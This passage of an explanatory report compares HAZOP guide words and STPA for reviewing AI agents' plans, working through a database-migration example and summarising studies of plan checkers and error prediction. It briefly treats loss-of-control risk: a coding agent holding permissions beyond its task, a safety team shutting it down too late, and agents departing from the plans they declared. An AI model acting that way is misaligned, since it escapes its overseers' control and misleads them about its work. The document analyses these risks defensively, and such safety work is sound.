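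**Locks** do that, by preventing other agents from changing something until the first has finished with it. A lock suits the backup well, since only the clean-up job wants to delete it. Locks work badly when agents need many things at once, because each may end up waiting for something the other has locked (a deadlock). Lyu and colleagues compared locks with other methods on their ten conflicts:

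| Method | Speed (taking turns = 1) | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| No coordination | About 1.5 | Only 13% of runs correct |
| Locks | 1.04 | 0.81 deadlocks per run |
| Start again if something has changed | 0.93 | 0.95 restarts per run, and 1.83 times the tokens |
| Tell the agent what changed and let it repair its work | 1.4 | Agent misjudged the message in 5 of 100 runs |

The last method, which they invented, did best, but it relies on the agent's judgement and on a way to undo most actions.

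**Steps that an agent can safely repeat** make it easier to recover from a dropped connection. Setting a stock level to 5 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but adding 5 twice increases it by 10. The agent can run step 4 again if the step replaces records that have the same customer number, but a second run creates duplicates if the step adds new rows. Even a repeatable step can do harm if the data has changed since the first run, as when an agent repeats the copy after customers have placed new orders.

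**Time limits** can apply to a step or to a check. The company might allow writes to stay off for 20 minutes, and require a new backup test if the last one is more than an hour old. A limit on a step also needs an instruction for what to do when time runs out, since an agent that just stops would leave writes off. A limit on the age of a check shortens the time between the check and the step that relies on it, but the result could still become outdated in that time.

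**A named owner** for each shared resource gives agents someone to ask before they change it. When Mediratta and colleagues told both agents about each other's tasks, pairs that agreed on an owner for the disputed code succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 29% for pairs that didn't. Some of the difference may be because easier tasks are also easier to divide.

An owner needs to know who relies on a resource as well as who may change it. In the cluster example, A changed only existing services and B only created new ones, so they never competed to change the same thing. The problem came from what B had read. The first agent could own the backup during the move, but it can't answer questions after its task ends, so a person or a permanent service should then take over until the company no longer needs the backup.

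## When the plan itself is wrong

In the previous section, agents did harm because their work overlapped or because conditions changed between steps. An agent can also do harm by carrying out every step correctly and at the intended time, if the plan is flawed. Flawed plans need different checks from faulty execution, in which an agent departs from a sound plan. (In the terms of *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a flawed plan is a mistake and faulty execution is a slip or lapse.)

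### Assuming that the steps are right

Most reviews of procedures look for faulty execution. Bridges and Clark treat a procedure's accuracy as a separate matter because traditional reviews already check it, as US regulations require, and because people sometimes depart from even the best procedure.

The second reason is sound, but the first holds only if the other reviews work. Henderson and Hunter found fundamental problems in procedures that staff had recently reviewed. HSE's *Revitalising procedures*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists incorrect or out-of-date procedures among the common reasons people don't follow them.

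Bridges and Clark partly deal with this by asking for procedures that are at least about 80% accurate. If the procedures fall below that level, they advise companies to write accurate ones as quickly as possible. In the meantime, the team studies the equipment in normal operation and adds general prompts such as "deviations during online maintenance". Bridges and Clark estimate that the team may find 10% of the possible accident scenarios in non-routine operation with these prompts. The team studies the steps once the new procedures are ready.

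They give little argument for the 80% figure, and the source they cite is PII's own training course. Some threshold makes sense, because a team learns little from studying departures from steps that nobody should perform. But they don't explain how to measure accuracy. If it means the share of correct steps, a set of procedures with 700 steps could pass with 140 wrong ones. The database plan would score 87.5% if step 8 were its only fault, even though that step deletes the old database.

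### Flaws that guide words can catch

The guide word "missing" prompts the team to look for steps that the written procedure leaves out. One of Bridges and Clark's examples is a procedure that doesn't tell the operator to open a pump's discharge valve before starting the pump. The team can notice this only if someone on it knows that the valve should be open.

Other guide words can reveal a flaw in the plan indirectly. In the refinery study, one deviation, closing the feed valves before stopping the pump, turned out to be the order written in the procedure. The team could recognise the flaw because operators usually stopped the pump first. A newly written plan has no history of use, although logs of similar tasks might help.

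### A plan that does harm when followed exactly

The original database plan deletes the old database as soon as writes resume. Suppose the agent performs all eight steps perfectly, and on the second day the new database starts corrupting records. The company can't switch back, because the old database is gone. It can restore the backup from step 1, but it would lose every change made since then.

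Applying guide words to step 8 doesn't identify this hazard:

| Guide word | Deviation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Agent never deletes the old database | Company pays for unneeded storage |
| Late | Agent deletes it a week later | Company pays for an extra week of storage |
| Out of sequence | Agent deletes it before switching the application | Application stops working |
| Other than | Agent deletes the new database | Customers' latest orders are lost |

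A team would rightly recommend safeguards against the last two deviations. But an agent that deletes the correct database right after step 7 has followed the procedure, so the worksheet has no row for it. The guideword "Missing" might prompt a reviewer to add a waiting period, but probably only if they already suspected that the deletion came too soon.

The deviations in the first two rows both leave the company safer than the plan does, which suggests that the plan itself may be wrong. A team looking for harm would probably note the storage cost and move on. It would do better to question any step that is safer to skip or delay than to perform.

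The HTA in an earlier section has the agent wait a week before step 8, which only partly solves the problem. Once new orders go into the new database, the old one falls further behind every day. To keep the old database usable as a fallback, the agent would also have to copy new orders to it during that week.

### Four questions to ask of a plan

Researchers in automated planning have a precise definition of a valid plan, which Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, use to test language models. If *s*₀ is the starting state and *a*₁ to *a*ₜ are the first *t* actions, each action changes the state in a known way:

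*s*ₜ = γ(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ)

A plan is executable if every action's preconditions hold in the state just before it. It is valid if it is executable and its final state satisfies the goal. These definitions give a reviewer two questions, whether the plan can be executed and whether it reaches the goal. A valid plan can still do harm or achieve a goal that nobody wanted, so the table adds a question for each of these problems.

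| Question | How to check | Problem in the original database plan |
|---|---|---|
| Does each step's precondition hold? | Assume that the earlier steps worked, and compare the result with what this step needs | Step 4 copies only the last changes, and no step copies the rest |
| Do the steps reach the goal? | Compare the final state with the goal | Matching row counts don't establish that every record is intact |
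| What does correct execution harm? | List what each step destroys, and who might still need it | Step 8 removes the way back |
| Did the agent understand the goal? | Describe the final state to whoever requested the work | Company may have wanted only a trial of the new server |

Step 8 passes the first two checks. The old database exists, so the agent can delete it, and the goal requires only that the application run on the new database with no records lost. The plan would fail the second check if the goal also required the company to be able to switch back for a week. A formal check can detect this kind of harm only if somebody has already written a requirement against it into the goal or the rules.

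### Walk-throughs and trial runs

Companies validate procedures partly by walking through them. HSE suggests that a team talk through the written procedure in the workplace and ask its users how they do the task and whether they always do it that way. Operators often keep "black books", private notes that may record a better method. If an informal method is quicker and equally safe, HSE wants it in the official procedure. Bridges and Clark make a walk-through optional in a hazard study because the company should already have done one after drafting the procedure.

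For the database plan, the agent or a reviewer could talk through the steps with the engineers who run the servers. One of them might mention that the finance team still takes its monthly figures from the old database. The plan's author could easily have missed this, and no analysis of the eight steps would reveal it.

A simulation tests the plan by running it without deviations. Bolton and colleagues did something similar for the radiation machine when they ran their model checker with no errors allowed. A trial run on copies of the databases would quickly show that no step copies most of the data, because the new database would be nearly empty. It would probably miss the flaw in step 8, since the deletion would succeed and the trial would end. The reviewer would have to introduce a fault after the last step and see whether the company could recover. The trial would also miss the finance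 team's reports unless somebody had included them in the simulation.

### How often models write flawed plans

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models 50 tasks, such as stacking blocks or assigning traffic to servers, and used software to check each action. Depending on the prompting method, 46% to 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold. Ten tasks were impossible, but the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts and almost always tried to produce a plan anyway. The researchers deliberately chose models without training in extended reasoning, all versions of GPT-4o or Gemini 2.0, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

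*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, some of them newer, on a wider range of tasks. A language model judged each plan against a reference solution. The table gives results for whole plans written before any action, with the error types matched roughly to the four questions. It omits two other types, misusing tools and inventing facts. A plan could contain several errors.

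| Result | Related question | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty logic, such as a missing prerequisite | Preconditions | 6.3% | 11.4% | 36.4% |
| Incomplete plan | Reaching the goal | 2.9% | 4.5% | 33.5% |
| Violation of a stated constraint | Harm, in part | 16.4% | 24.4% | 43.7% |
| Misunderstood goal | Understanding the goal | 0.3% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| Fully correct plan | All | 74.5% | 64.1% | 19.5% |

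The newer models made far fewer logical errors and left out much less. Violating a constraint was the most common error for all three models. Misunderstood goals were rare, perhaps because the tasks spelled out what the user wanted. When Sun and colleagues removed information that a task needed, GPT-5 declined to plan in only 40% of cases.

The benchmark has no category for harm that doesn't break a stated constraint. A judge could therefore mark a plan like the database plan as fully correct despite step 8, if nobody had told the model to keep a way to roll back.

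Extra tools also made plans worse. On a subset of tasks, the share of GPT-5's plans that were correct fell from 77% to 55% when it had irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. Restricting an agent to a short list of tools may therefore improve its plans as well as limit the damage it can do.

### Checking a plan before it runs

*SAGE* (2026) describes a checker for robots' plans that needs only about 250 lines of rules, and no calls to a language model, to check preconditions. For example, it can block an attempt to pick up an object the robot hasn't found. The plans examined in the paper averaged two to three times as many steps as the reference plans, and often succeeded only because the agents kept retrying after failures.

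In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes its plan in a formal language, with a branch for each possible result. Software then verifies that every tool call meets its preconditions, that the agent can't get stuck partway, and that every possible route through the plan obeys the company's rules. In one example, an airline allows an agent to cancel a reservation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours and hasn't yet flown. The agent's plan looks up the booking and cancels it if it was made within the last 24 hours. The software rejects the plan before the agent calls any tool, because no step checks whether the customer has flown.

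The same software would probably reject the original database plan, which doesn't say what to do if the row counts differ. It would accept the immediate deletion in step 8 unless the company had a rule against it.

In tests on 207 tasks with four models, SOTERIA's agents broke none of the specified rules and completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as the best alternatives. The design guarantees the first result, because a monitor also blocks any call that would break a rule. A language model drafts the rules and people check them, so how well the system works depends on how well they check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, similarly warns that the rules may be wrong, the formal model may be inaccurate, and blocking individual actions may not make the whole task safe.

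Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, take a different approach for tasks without a formal model. Their system plans how to recover from cyberattacks. They call an action hallucinated if it doesn't shorten the expected time to finish the task:

expected time remaining after the action ≥ expected time remaining before it

Both sides assume that the agent chooses the best possible later actions. Patching a vulnerability that doesn't exist is a hallucinated action, because it doesn't bring the recovery any closer.

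The definition depends heavily on what counts as finishing the task. If the database task ends when the application runs on the new server, testing the backup might count as hallucinated, because it adds a step without bringing completion closer. Deleting the old database early would not count as hallucinated if the task required deleting it. Hammar and colleagues avoid some of this problem by including safeguards in the goal. They count a recovery as complete only when, among other things, the company has preserved the evidence and protected its systems against the same attack.

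The system can't observe the expected time directly, so it asks the model for three possible actions and a prediction of the time remaining after each. It then measures how closely the predictions agree:

consistency = exp(−0.3 × sum of squared differences from the average)

Three identical predictions score 1. Predictions of 5, 5 and 6 score about 0.82, which is below the threshold of 0.9, so the system doesn't act. It gets feedback on its preferred action, for instance from a simulated copy of the network, and tries again.

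On 25 incidents, the system needed an average of 12 actions to recover, compared with 16 for the best of three larger models. Its model's extra training may explain some of this advantage. Removing the option to abstain raised the probability of a hallucinated action from 2% to 6%. However, about half of the requests for feedback were unnecessary, and the method can't detect an error that all three predictions share, such as missing the danger of deleting the old database immediately.

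### Does the plan or its execution matter more?

There is a good case for concentrating on execution. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) gave agents plans based on experts' annotations, but the best of three small models completed only 36% of the tasks. Common problems included links that didn't exist and actions that had no effect. Better plans can also improve execution only slightly. When Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o revise its plans for customer-service tasks after a critique, the share of correct plans rose from 35% to 66%, but its average score for carrying out the tasks rose only from 0.56 to 0.63.

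Agents also depart from their plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, found that agents completed the steps in the declared order in only 12% to 45% of runs on three benchmarks, and did worse with longer plans. These figures are rough because even two people judging the same runs agreed only modestly (a kappa of 0.35).

Following a plan more strictly doesn't always help much. On simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48% of the time when it could depart from its plan, and 56% when software held it to a fixed one. It did much better when the software divided the task into sub-goals (84%) or tried several plans and chose the best result (92%). Oota and colleagues also found almost no relation between a plan's judged quality and whether the task succeeded, but the judge gave most plans high marks, which makes any relation hard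 to detect.

One argument for concentrating on the plan is that software tools usually do exactly what a valid call specifies. A company might also use the same plan to move 500 databases, repeating any flaw in it, with no experienced operator there to hesitate before each deletion. Software can often detect faulty execution by comparing the log with the plan, but if the agent follows a flawed plan exactly, the two match and every step appears successful.

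The benchmarks above mostly measure whether agents finish their tasks, so they are a poor guide to which errors do more harm. An agent that gets stuck on a broken link fails but may do no damage, while one that moves the database and immediately deletes the old copy would count as a success. When steps can't be undone, the plan therefore deserves more attention than the failure rates alone would justify.

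The distinction between faulty execution and a flawed plan also breaks down when an agent revises its plan as it works. Suppose the comparison in step 5 times out, and the agent reads the empty result as "no differences". That is faulty execution. If the agent then removes a second comparison from the plan as unnecessary, it creates a flawed plan, which it may follow perfectly.

Aghzal and colleagues found that one round of revision improved success, even though the share of experts' steps missing from the agents' formal plans rose from 2% to 15%. Some of those steps may have been unnecessary, but a reviewer who approved the first plan would not know which ones the agent had dropped. Software can easily recheck preconditions after every revision. If a revision adds a destructive step or moves one earlier, the agent should stop until somebody has considered what the new plan would harm even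 if executed correctly.

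## Unsafe control actions compared with procedural guide words

Guide words did not reveal the flaw in step 8 of the original database plan because the analyst applies them to the steps as written. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst instead lists the outcomes to avoid and then looks for every command that could cause them, whether or not it appears in a procedure.

Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. In one of their examples, a hire-car company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on the local ferries moved with their engines off, so drivers couldn't start them in port. The ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

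### The four stages

An STPA begins with losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people involved find unacceptable, such as a death or a leak of private data. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the database move, one loss is "the company permanently loses customer records". One hazard is "only one up-to-date copy of the records exists", which leads to that loss if the disk fails. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint, that the company must always have a second up-to-date copy. Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than seven to ten hazards, because it is harder to see what is missing from a long list.

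Next, the analyst draws a control structure, which is a diagram showing which people and systems can command which others and what feedback they get back. An engineer instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the servers, and the nightly clean-up job sends commands to the backup storage. Each controller acts on a model of the thing it controls, and that model may be wrong.

The third stage is to find unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. There are four types:

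1. The controller doesn't give the command, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or out of order.
4. The controller stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

Leveson and Thomas use an airliner's automatic brakes as their main example. The plane needs them when it lands, but braking during a normal takeoff could stop it from gaining enough speed. They point out that engineers would never include a command that was unsafe in every context, so each entry has to give the context, along with the controller, the type, the command and the hazard.

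Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain why a controller might give an unsafe command or why a safe command might have no effect. For example, the wheel-speed reading may briefly drop to zero while the anti-skid system is working, so the controller registers the plane as already stopped and the automatic brakes don't engage. In another scenario, the crew leave a faulty brake controller switched on because their procedure has no step for turning it off. STPA can therefore identify a flaw in a written procedure, but the flaw enters the analysis as the cause of an unsafe action.

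### One command in several contexts

The table applies the four types to the command "delete the old database". The entries are illustrative.

| Type | Context that makes it unsafe | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The move finished months ago, and nobody updates the old server's security | Outsiders could read customers' records |
| Given | No other up-to-date copy exists besides the new database | Only one up-to-date copy exists |
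| Too early, too late or out of order | Some copies of the application still use the old database | Customers can't place orders |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The deletion runs table by table and stops halfway | Records remain on a server that the company believes is empty |

The second entry identifies the flaw in step 8, because the deletion leaves the company with only one up-to-date copy. Waiting a week doesn't remove the hazard unless the company also keeps the old database up to date or regularly backs up the new one.

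The first entry also differs from the earlier guide-word analysis, in which skipping the deletion only wasted some of the company's storage. A team using guide words could have thought of the security risk, but an analyst who has already listed leaked data as a loss is more likely to think of it.

The analyst treats commands outside the plan in the same way. "Delete file" appears in none of the eight steps, but both the agent and the clean-up job can give it. The analyst asks when the command would be unsafe and might answer "when the file is the only backup". This covers both an agent clearing a full disk and the nightly clean-up job, and nobody has to predict either event. If the agent can make 200 different calls, the four types give 800 combinations, compared with the 1,800 possible insertions counted earlier. Most of the calls can't contribute to any of the hazards, so the analyst can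 dismiss them quickly.

This only works if the control structure includes the command and the clean-up job. It is also less useful for general-purpose tools, since a command such as "run program" has too many unsafe contexts to list.

### Guide words and types side by side

The table compares the guide words from earlier sections with the four types.

| Guide word | Closest STPA type | Difference |
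|---|---|---|
| Skip | Not given | Little |
| Missing | Not given | The gap in the procedure appears later, as a cause |
| Part of | Not given, or stopped too soon | Depends on whether the step is several commands or one long one |
| More, less | Given in the wrong amount, or for the wrong time | STPA separates amount from duration |
| Quicker, slower | Given in the wrong amount | Only if the command specifies a speed |
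| Reverse, opposite | Given in the wrong direction | Little |
| Out of sequence, before, after, early, late | Too early, too late or out of order | STPA puts clock time and order together |
| Too long, too short | Stopped too soon or applied too long | Only for commands that last |
| Other than | One command not given, another given | Analyst makes two entries |
| As well as | Given | Analyst examines each extra command by name |
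| Repeated | Given | The context must mention that the controller has already given the command |
| Unclear | **No partner** | Possible cause in a loss scenario |
| Interference effects from others | **No partner** | Analyst may notice it from the control structure |
| **No partner** | Given as the procedure intends, in an unsafe context | Step 8 of the original plan |

Most of the procedural guide words match a type of unsafe control action in STPA reasonably well, so the prompts are not the main difference between the methods. "Repeated" is easy to miss in STPA because there is no separate type for it. An analyst considering a payment command might think of paying the wrong amount or too late, but not of an agent that pays twice after losing its connection.

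Whether an error belongs to the fourth type depends on how the analyst describes the command. Leveson and Thomas apply this type only to commands that last for some time. If "stop writes" and "resume writes" are separate commands, an agent that leaves writes off for six hours has given "resume writes" too late, which is the third type. If the analyst treats "hold writes" as one continuous command, the same error is the fourth type. The classification makes little difference as long as the analyst finds the error.

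Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete". This is plausible, since a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and any command it gives has a time and perhaps a duration. But PII's two phrases, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong", are complete in much the same way. A complete set of categories doesn't supply facts the analyst lacks, such as that the finance team still uses the old database. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which discusses the accident model behind STPA, warns that people are more likely to treat passing an analysis as proof of safety when the analysis is more detailed.

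### What STPA costs

Drawing the control structure takes time, and it is hard to tell whether the result is complete. A procedural review can start from the written steps. For the database plan, an analyst using STPA would have to find out which other programs can change the data and what information each controller has about the others. The problem with the clean-up job shows why this information is valuable, but gathering it may be too much work for a plan that an agent will use once.

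STPA also doesn't take the analyst through a long sequence in order. "Out of order" prompts them to ask whether a command could come at the wrong point, but STPA doesn't require them to check, step by step, that each action creates the conditions required for the next. Applied to the 700 steps at Phillips, STPA would produce a list of commands and unsafe contexts, which operators would find harder to compare with their procedures than a worksheet that follows the order of the steps.

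Analysts can add the sequence to STPA themselves. In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) studied a delivery drone that had learned to fly by trial and error. They couldn't divide its single neural network into separate controllers, so they divided the mission into three phases (takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing) and looked for unsafe actions in each. They still trained the drone on the whole mission. An agent's plan already has steps, so a reviewer could adapt STPA in a similar way with less effort.

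HAZOP and STPA also treat safeguards differently. A HAZOP team records the existing safeguards and may judge them adequate. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard might not work. At Texas City, one HAZOP team listed the level instruments as protection against overfilling the tower, and a separate review used them to argue that overfilling wasn't credible. Under STPA's rule, overfilling would have stayed on the list of things to prevent. However, the rule keeps many well-protected errors on the list, and someone still has to decide which ones deserve more work.

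### Comparisons on the same system

In their STPA handbook, Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, including HAZOP, STPA found everything the other method found and more, at much lower cost. Leveson developed STPA. They give no specific references for the claim, only a general pointer to workshop presentations.

The most direct comparison with HAZOP here is less favourable to STPA. In *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (2023), Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues studied a design for driverless vehicles that carry containers around a port on roads shared with trucks and pedestrians. Three researchers used STPA and two used HAZOP. The teams took about the same time and found mostly similar scenarios, many of which involved commands that were late or in the wrong order.

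The differences came mainly from the assumptions behind the methods. HAZOP teams look for departures from the design, so they tend to assume that the system is safe when it works as intended. They may also forget to ask whether the controller receives confirmation that its command was carried out. STPA helped with both problems, and its control structure made gaps in the design easier to see. But the STPA team needed a much better understanding of its method, and the long written entries sometimes made group work difficult.

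Heikkilä and colleagues did not conclude that either method was better. Their evidence is limited because the teams were small, discussed the system together at the start, and judged the results by experience instead of counting scenarios. Even so, the two methods took similar amounts of time, which casts some doubt on the claim that STPA takes much less.

In a 2014 review for the Finnish research centre VTT, Teikari noted that in some systems STPA had found faults that traditional methods had missed. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) instead adapts HAZOP, which it describes as easier to conduct and clearer to communicate.

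*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies both approaches to a breast screening procedure. The team is developing a robot to support patients who can't hold the position needed for an X-ray. Staff can't hold these patients because of the radiation. The team divided the procedure into eight stages and applied five guide words derived from HAZOP to its actions and decisions: "omission", "commission", "early", "late" and "value". "Value" refers to wrong information or a wrong physical output, such as too much force.

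The guide words identified many timing errors, such as the robot moving before it had confirmed the patient's posture, and wrong values caused by poor calibration. "Early" and "late" added little when applied to decisions, because a late decision usually showed up as a missing or incorrect one. A reviewer could save some time by leaving these two words out for an agent's decisions, but should keep them for checks whose results can go out of date.

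Stefanakos and colleagues used STPA only for the actions of radiographers and patients, so the study can't show which method finds more. They found that a radiographer might approve a posture before the patient is still, and that a patient might move before the robot has returned to a safe position. The two analyses led to some of the same remedies, including a pause after each change of posture and a new check after any interruption. They also listed the unsafe actions stage by stage, which kept the order of the procedure.

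### STPA applied to agents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a language-model coding agent that an AI company uses internally. The control structure has three controllers: the safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent. The paper lists eight hazards, including the agent having more permissions than its task requires.

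They derived up to three constraints from each hazard. For excess permissions, the company must limit the agent to what its current task needs, detect and revoke any extra permissions, and undo any changes the agent made with them. In the database plan, the agent would get permission to delete the old database only at step 8.3. If it already had that permission at step 4, the company would have to detect and revoke it before the agent used it.

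One of their unsafe control actions is that the safety team shuts down the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The team may not have received the warning, or may have spent too long deciding. A reviewer going through the agent's plan would probably miss this, because the shutdown is not one of the agent's steps, so the plan has no step to which the reviewer could apply the guide word "late".

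Carlucci and colleagues decided against HAZOP partly because it assumes well-defined parts with a clear purpose. This is a good objection for an agent that does open-ended coding work, but a weaker one for a written plan, where each step can have a stated purpose. They worked from public documents and did not test whether the hazards they identified occur in practice. They also acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly have drawn a different control structure and found different hazards (a later section covers how well analysts agree).

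*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to help with hazard analysis. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and the engineer on call. One unsafe control action is emailing a report while validation errors are unresolved. Sending the report is a normal part of the tool's work and is unsafe only in this context, much like deleting the old database.

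*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) has the closest application to an ordinary agent's tool calls. Its example is a calendar assistant that resolves scheduling conflicts with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The assistant moves the meeting, and its email to colleagues reveals the reason.

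Doshi and colleagues adapted STPA by listing everyone the assistant affects, including the other people at the meeting, and asking what each of them values. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely news, so another loss is a delay in telling them about a change. From these losses they derived two rules that software can check:

- An email must not contain information that is private to anyone other than its recipient, unless the user has agreed to share it.
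- After every change to an event, the assistant must immediately send one email to each attendee.

The company can enforce such rules by blocking some sequences of calls, requiring others, allowing safe ones without asking, and having the user confirm doubtful ones.

A reviewer could have reached both rules using guide words. Applying "as well as" to the email would lead the reviewer to consider that it might contain something extra, and applying "skip" that the assistant might not send it. Starting with losses probably helped mainly by drawing attention to the other attendees, whom a reviewer working through the assistant's steps might not have considered. The published example goes from losses to requirements without a control structure or a table of the four types, so it is a weak test of full STPA.

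To test the rules, Doshi and colleagues built a formal model of the assistant and had software search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the software quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With them, it found none, and the assistant could still reschedule meetings and notify people. They had not yet built the software that would check a real agent's calls. The first rule also depends on correct labels for all data, so if the calendar marked the medical appointment as public, the assistant could reveal it without breaking the rule.

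## How well analysts agree and how often their predictions come true

Different analysts may find different hazards in the same system when they use STPA or any other method that relies on their judgement of which errors are credible. Researchers therefore test whether a method is reliable (analysts get similar results each time they use it) and valid (the errors they predict do happen).

### Scoring a list of predictions

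To test validity, researchers compare an analyst's predictions with errors that people actually made. Every error the analyst could have predicted falls into one of four groups:

| | Error happened | Error did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst predicted it | Hit | False alarm |
| Analyst did not predict it | Miss | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the share of real errors that the analyst predicted. The false-alarm rate is the share of errors that never happened but that the analyst predicted anyway. The sensitivity index (SI) combines them:

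SI = [hit rate + (1 − false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2

A perfect analyst scores 1. An analyst who guesses, predicting each possible error with a probability of 30%, will predict about 30% of the errors that occur and correctly leave out about 70% of those that don't, for a score of about (0.3 + 0.7) ÷ 2 = 0.5. Guessing with any other probability gives about the same score, and so does predicting every error or none.

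The index can make a mediocre analyst look good. In *Validating TAFEI*, Stanton and Baber print the full counts for 36 students who used TAFEI to predict the errors people make when buying chocolate from a vending machine. On their first attempt, the students predicted an average of 4.3 of the nine errors that happened and 1.5 that didn't, leaving 67.5 correct rejections:

- Hit rate = 4.3 ÷ 9 = 0.48
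- False-alarm rate = 1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 67.5) = 0.02
- SI = (0.48 + 0.98) ÷ 2 = 0.73

The students missed more than half of the errors. Their score of 0.73 looks better than it is because the scale effectively starts at 0.5. The number of correct rejections also depends on how many errors the method could have listed. Stanton and Baber calculated it by subtracting the hits, misses and false alarms from the 78 cells of the TAFEI matrix. With only 20 cells, the same predictions would have scored 0.67. SHERPA and the Human Error Template produce lists of different lengths, so scores for different methods are not fully comparable.

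### The vending-machine studies

Stanton and Baber compared three groups of 36 undergraduates. All attended a lecture on human error and watched a video. One group then relied on its own judgement, while the other two had an extra hour of training in SHERPA or TAFEI and received a finished HTA of the task. The researchers observed 75 purchases without telling the customers beforehand and saw nine types of error.

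Both trained groups predicted more of the nine errors than the group without a method, which averaged 2.8. This is reasonable evidence that a structured method helps, but some of the benefit may have come from the extra hour or the HTA rather than from the error modes or the matrix. The study also didn't test whether students could write a good HTA themselves, which beginners find hard.

In a second experiment, students analysed the same machine three times. The 25 who used SHERPA scored 0.76, 0.74 and 0.73, while the 36 who used TAFEI scored 0.73, 0.78 and 0.79. Before trying again a week later, the TAFEI students could see the errors that customers had made, so they may have improved partly by remembering them, but they still missed 40%.

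The first scores for the two techniques are close, but they describe very different lists:

| First attempt | SHERPA | TAFEI |
|---|---|---|
| Hits, out of nine | About 6.5 | 4.3 |
| False alarms | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Share of predictions that came true | About 30% | 74% |
| Sensitivity index | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The number of SHERPA hits is an estimate, based on the hit rate of 0.72 implied by an index of 0.76 and a false-alarm rate of about 20%. The index gives the two rates equal weight, so it can't determine which list is better for a task where misses and false alarms differ in how much harm they do. A designer of vending machines might prefer the TAFEI list, since investigating 15 false alarms wastes time. A reviewer of a plan that deletes a database should probably prefer the SHERPA list, because dismissing a false alarm takes a few minutes and a miss could destroy the company's records.

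Reliability was moderate. Correlations between students' scores on different attempts were mostly about 0.4 to 0.6 (1 would mean the scores kept exactly the same pattern). These correlations show only whether the students who did well once did well again. They don't measure whether different students agreed, or whether a student produced the same list each time, since two different lists could get the same score.

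Stanton and Baber's counts for each error suggest that the students often didn't predict the same errors. On the first attempt with TAFEI, 29 of the 36 students predicted that a customer would forget to pick up the change, 19 that a customer would fail to turn the handle, and only one that a customer would push the flap too early, though all three errors happened.

Some of the false alarms may have been good predictions. By the third attempt, 19 students predicted that a customer would put in coins and then leave. None of the 75 customers did this, so it counted as a false alarm, but it is easy to imagine somebody doing it. If an error happens once in 100 purchases, there is a 47% chance of not seeing it in 75. If it happens once in 1,000, the chance is 93%. Missing rare errors matters little when people are buying chocolate but more in a hazard study, because many of the errors that such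 a study most needs to find are rare.

Experts seem to do better than students. An earlier study covered more than 300 transactions at ticket machines on the London Underground. An expert using SHERPA predicted 12 types of error, nine of which happened, and an expert using TAFEI predicted ten, all of which happened. However, the study used only two analysts, and TAFEI's inventors carried out all of these tests of their method.

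### Landing an airliner

In *Predicting pilot error*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2009) had 37 students predict the errors that pilots make during an approach and landing, using the Human Error Template, SHERPA, Human Error HAZOP or HEIST. The researchers compared these predictions with 57 types of error that 46 pilots had reported in a survey.

The Human Error Template did best, with an index of 0.66 and a hit rate of 0.88. Finding 88% of the errors sounds excellent, but the two figures together imply a high false-alarm rate:

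0.66 = [0.88 + (1 − false-alarm rate)] ÷ 2, so the false-alarm rate ≈ 0.56

The students therefore predicted more than half of the possible errors that no pilot had reported. If the possible errors were the 384 combinations of 32 steps and 12 error modes, the students would have made about 50 correct predictions and more than 180 false ones, and a reviewer would still have to decide which to take seriously.

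The results are hard to interpret because the study used students instead of experts and a survey instead of observed errors. The students presumably knew much less about the flight deck than the engineers and pilots who would do this work for a manufacturer, which probably lowered their scores. Pilots answering a survey may forget errors, prefer not to admit them or never notice them. However, a survey covers years of flying, so it can pick up rarer errors than an afternoon of watching people use a vending machine.

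### Tests of STPA and other systems methods

More recently, researchers have tested methods that examine a whole system of people, equipment and organisations. It is hard to observe such a system for long enough to see many failures, so researchers usually compare an analyst's predictions with a reference analysis. A match means that the analyst agreed with whoever wrote the reference, which is weaker evidence than a prediction that came true.

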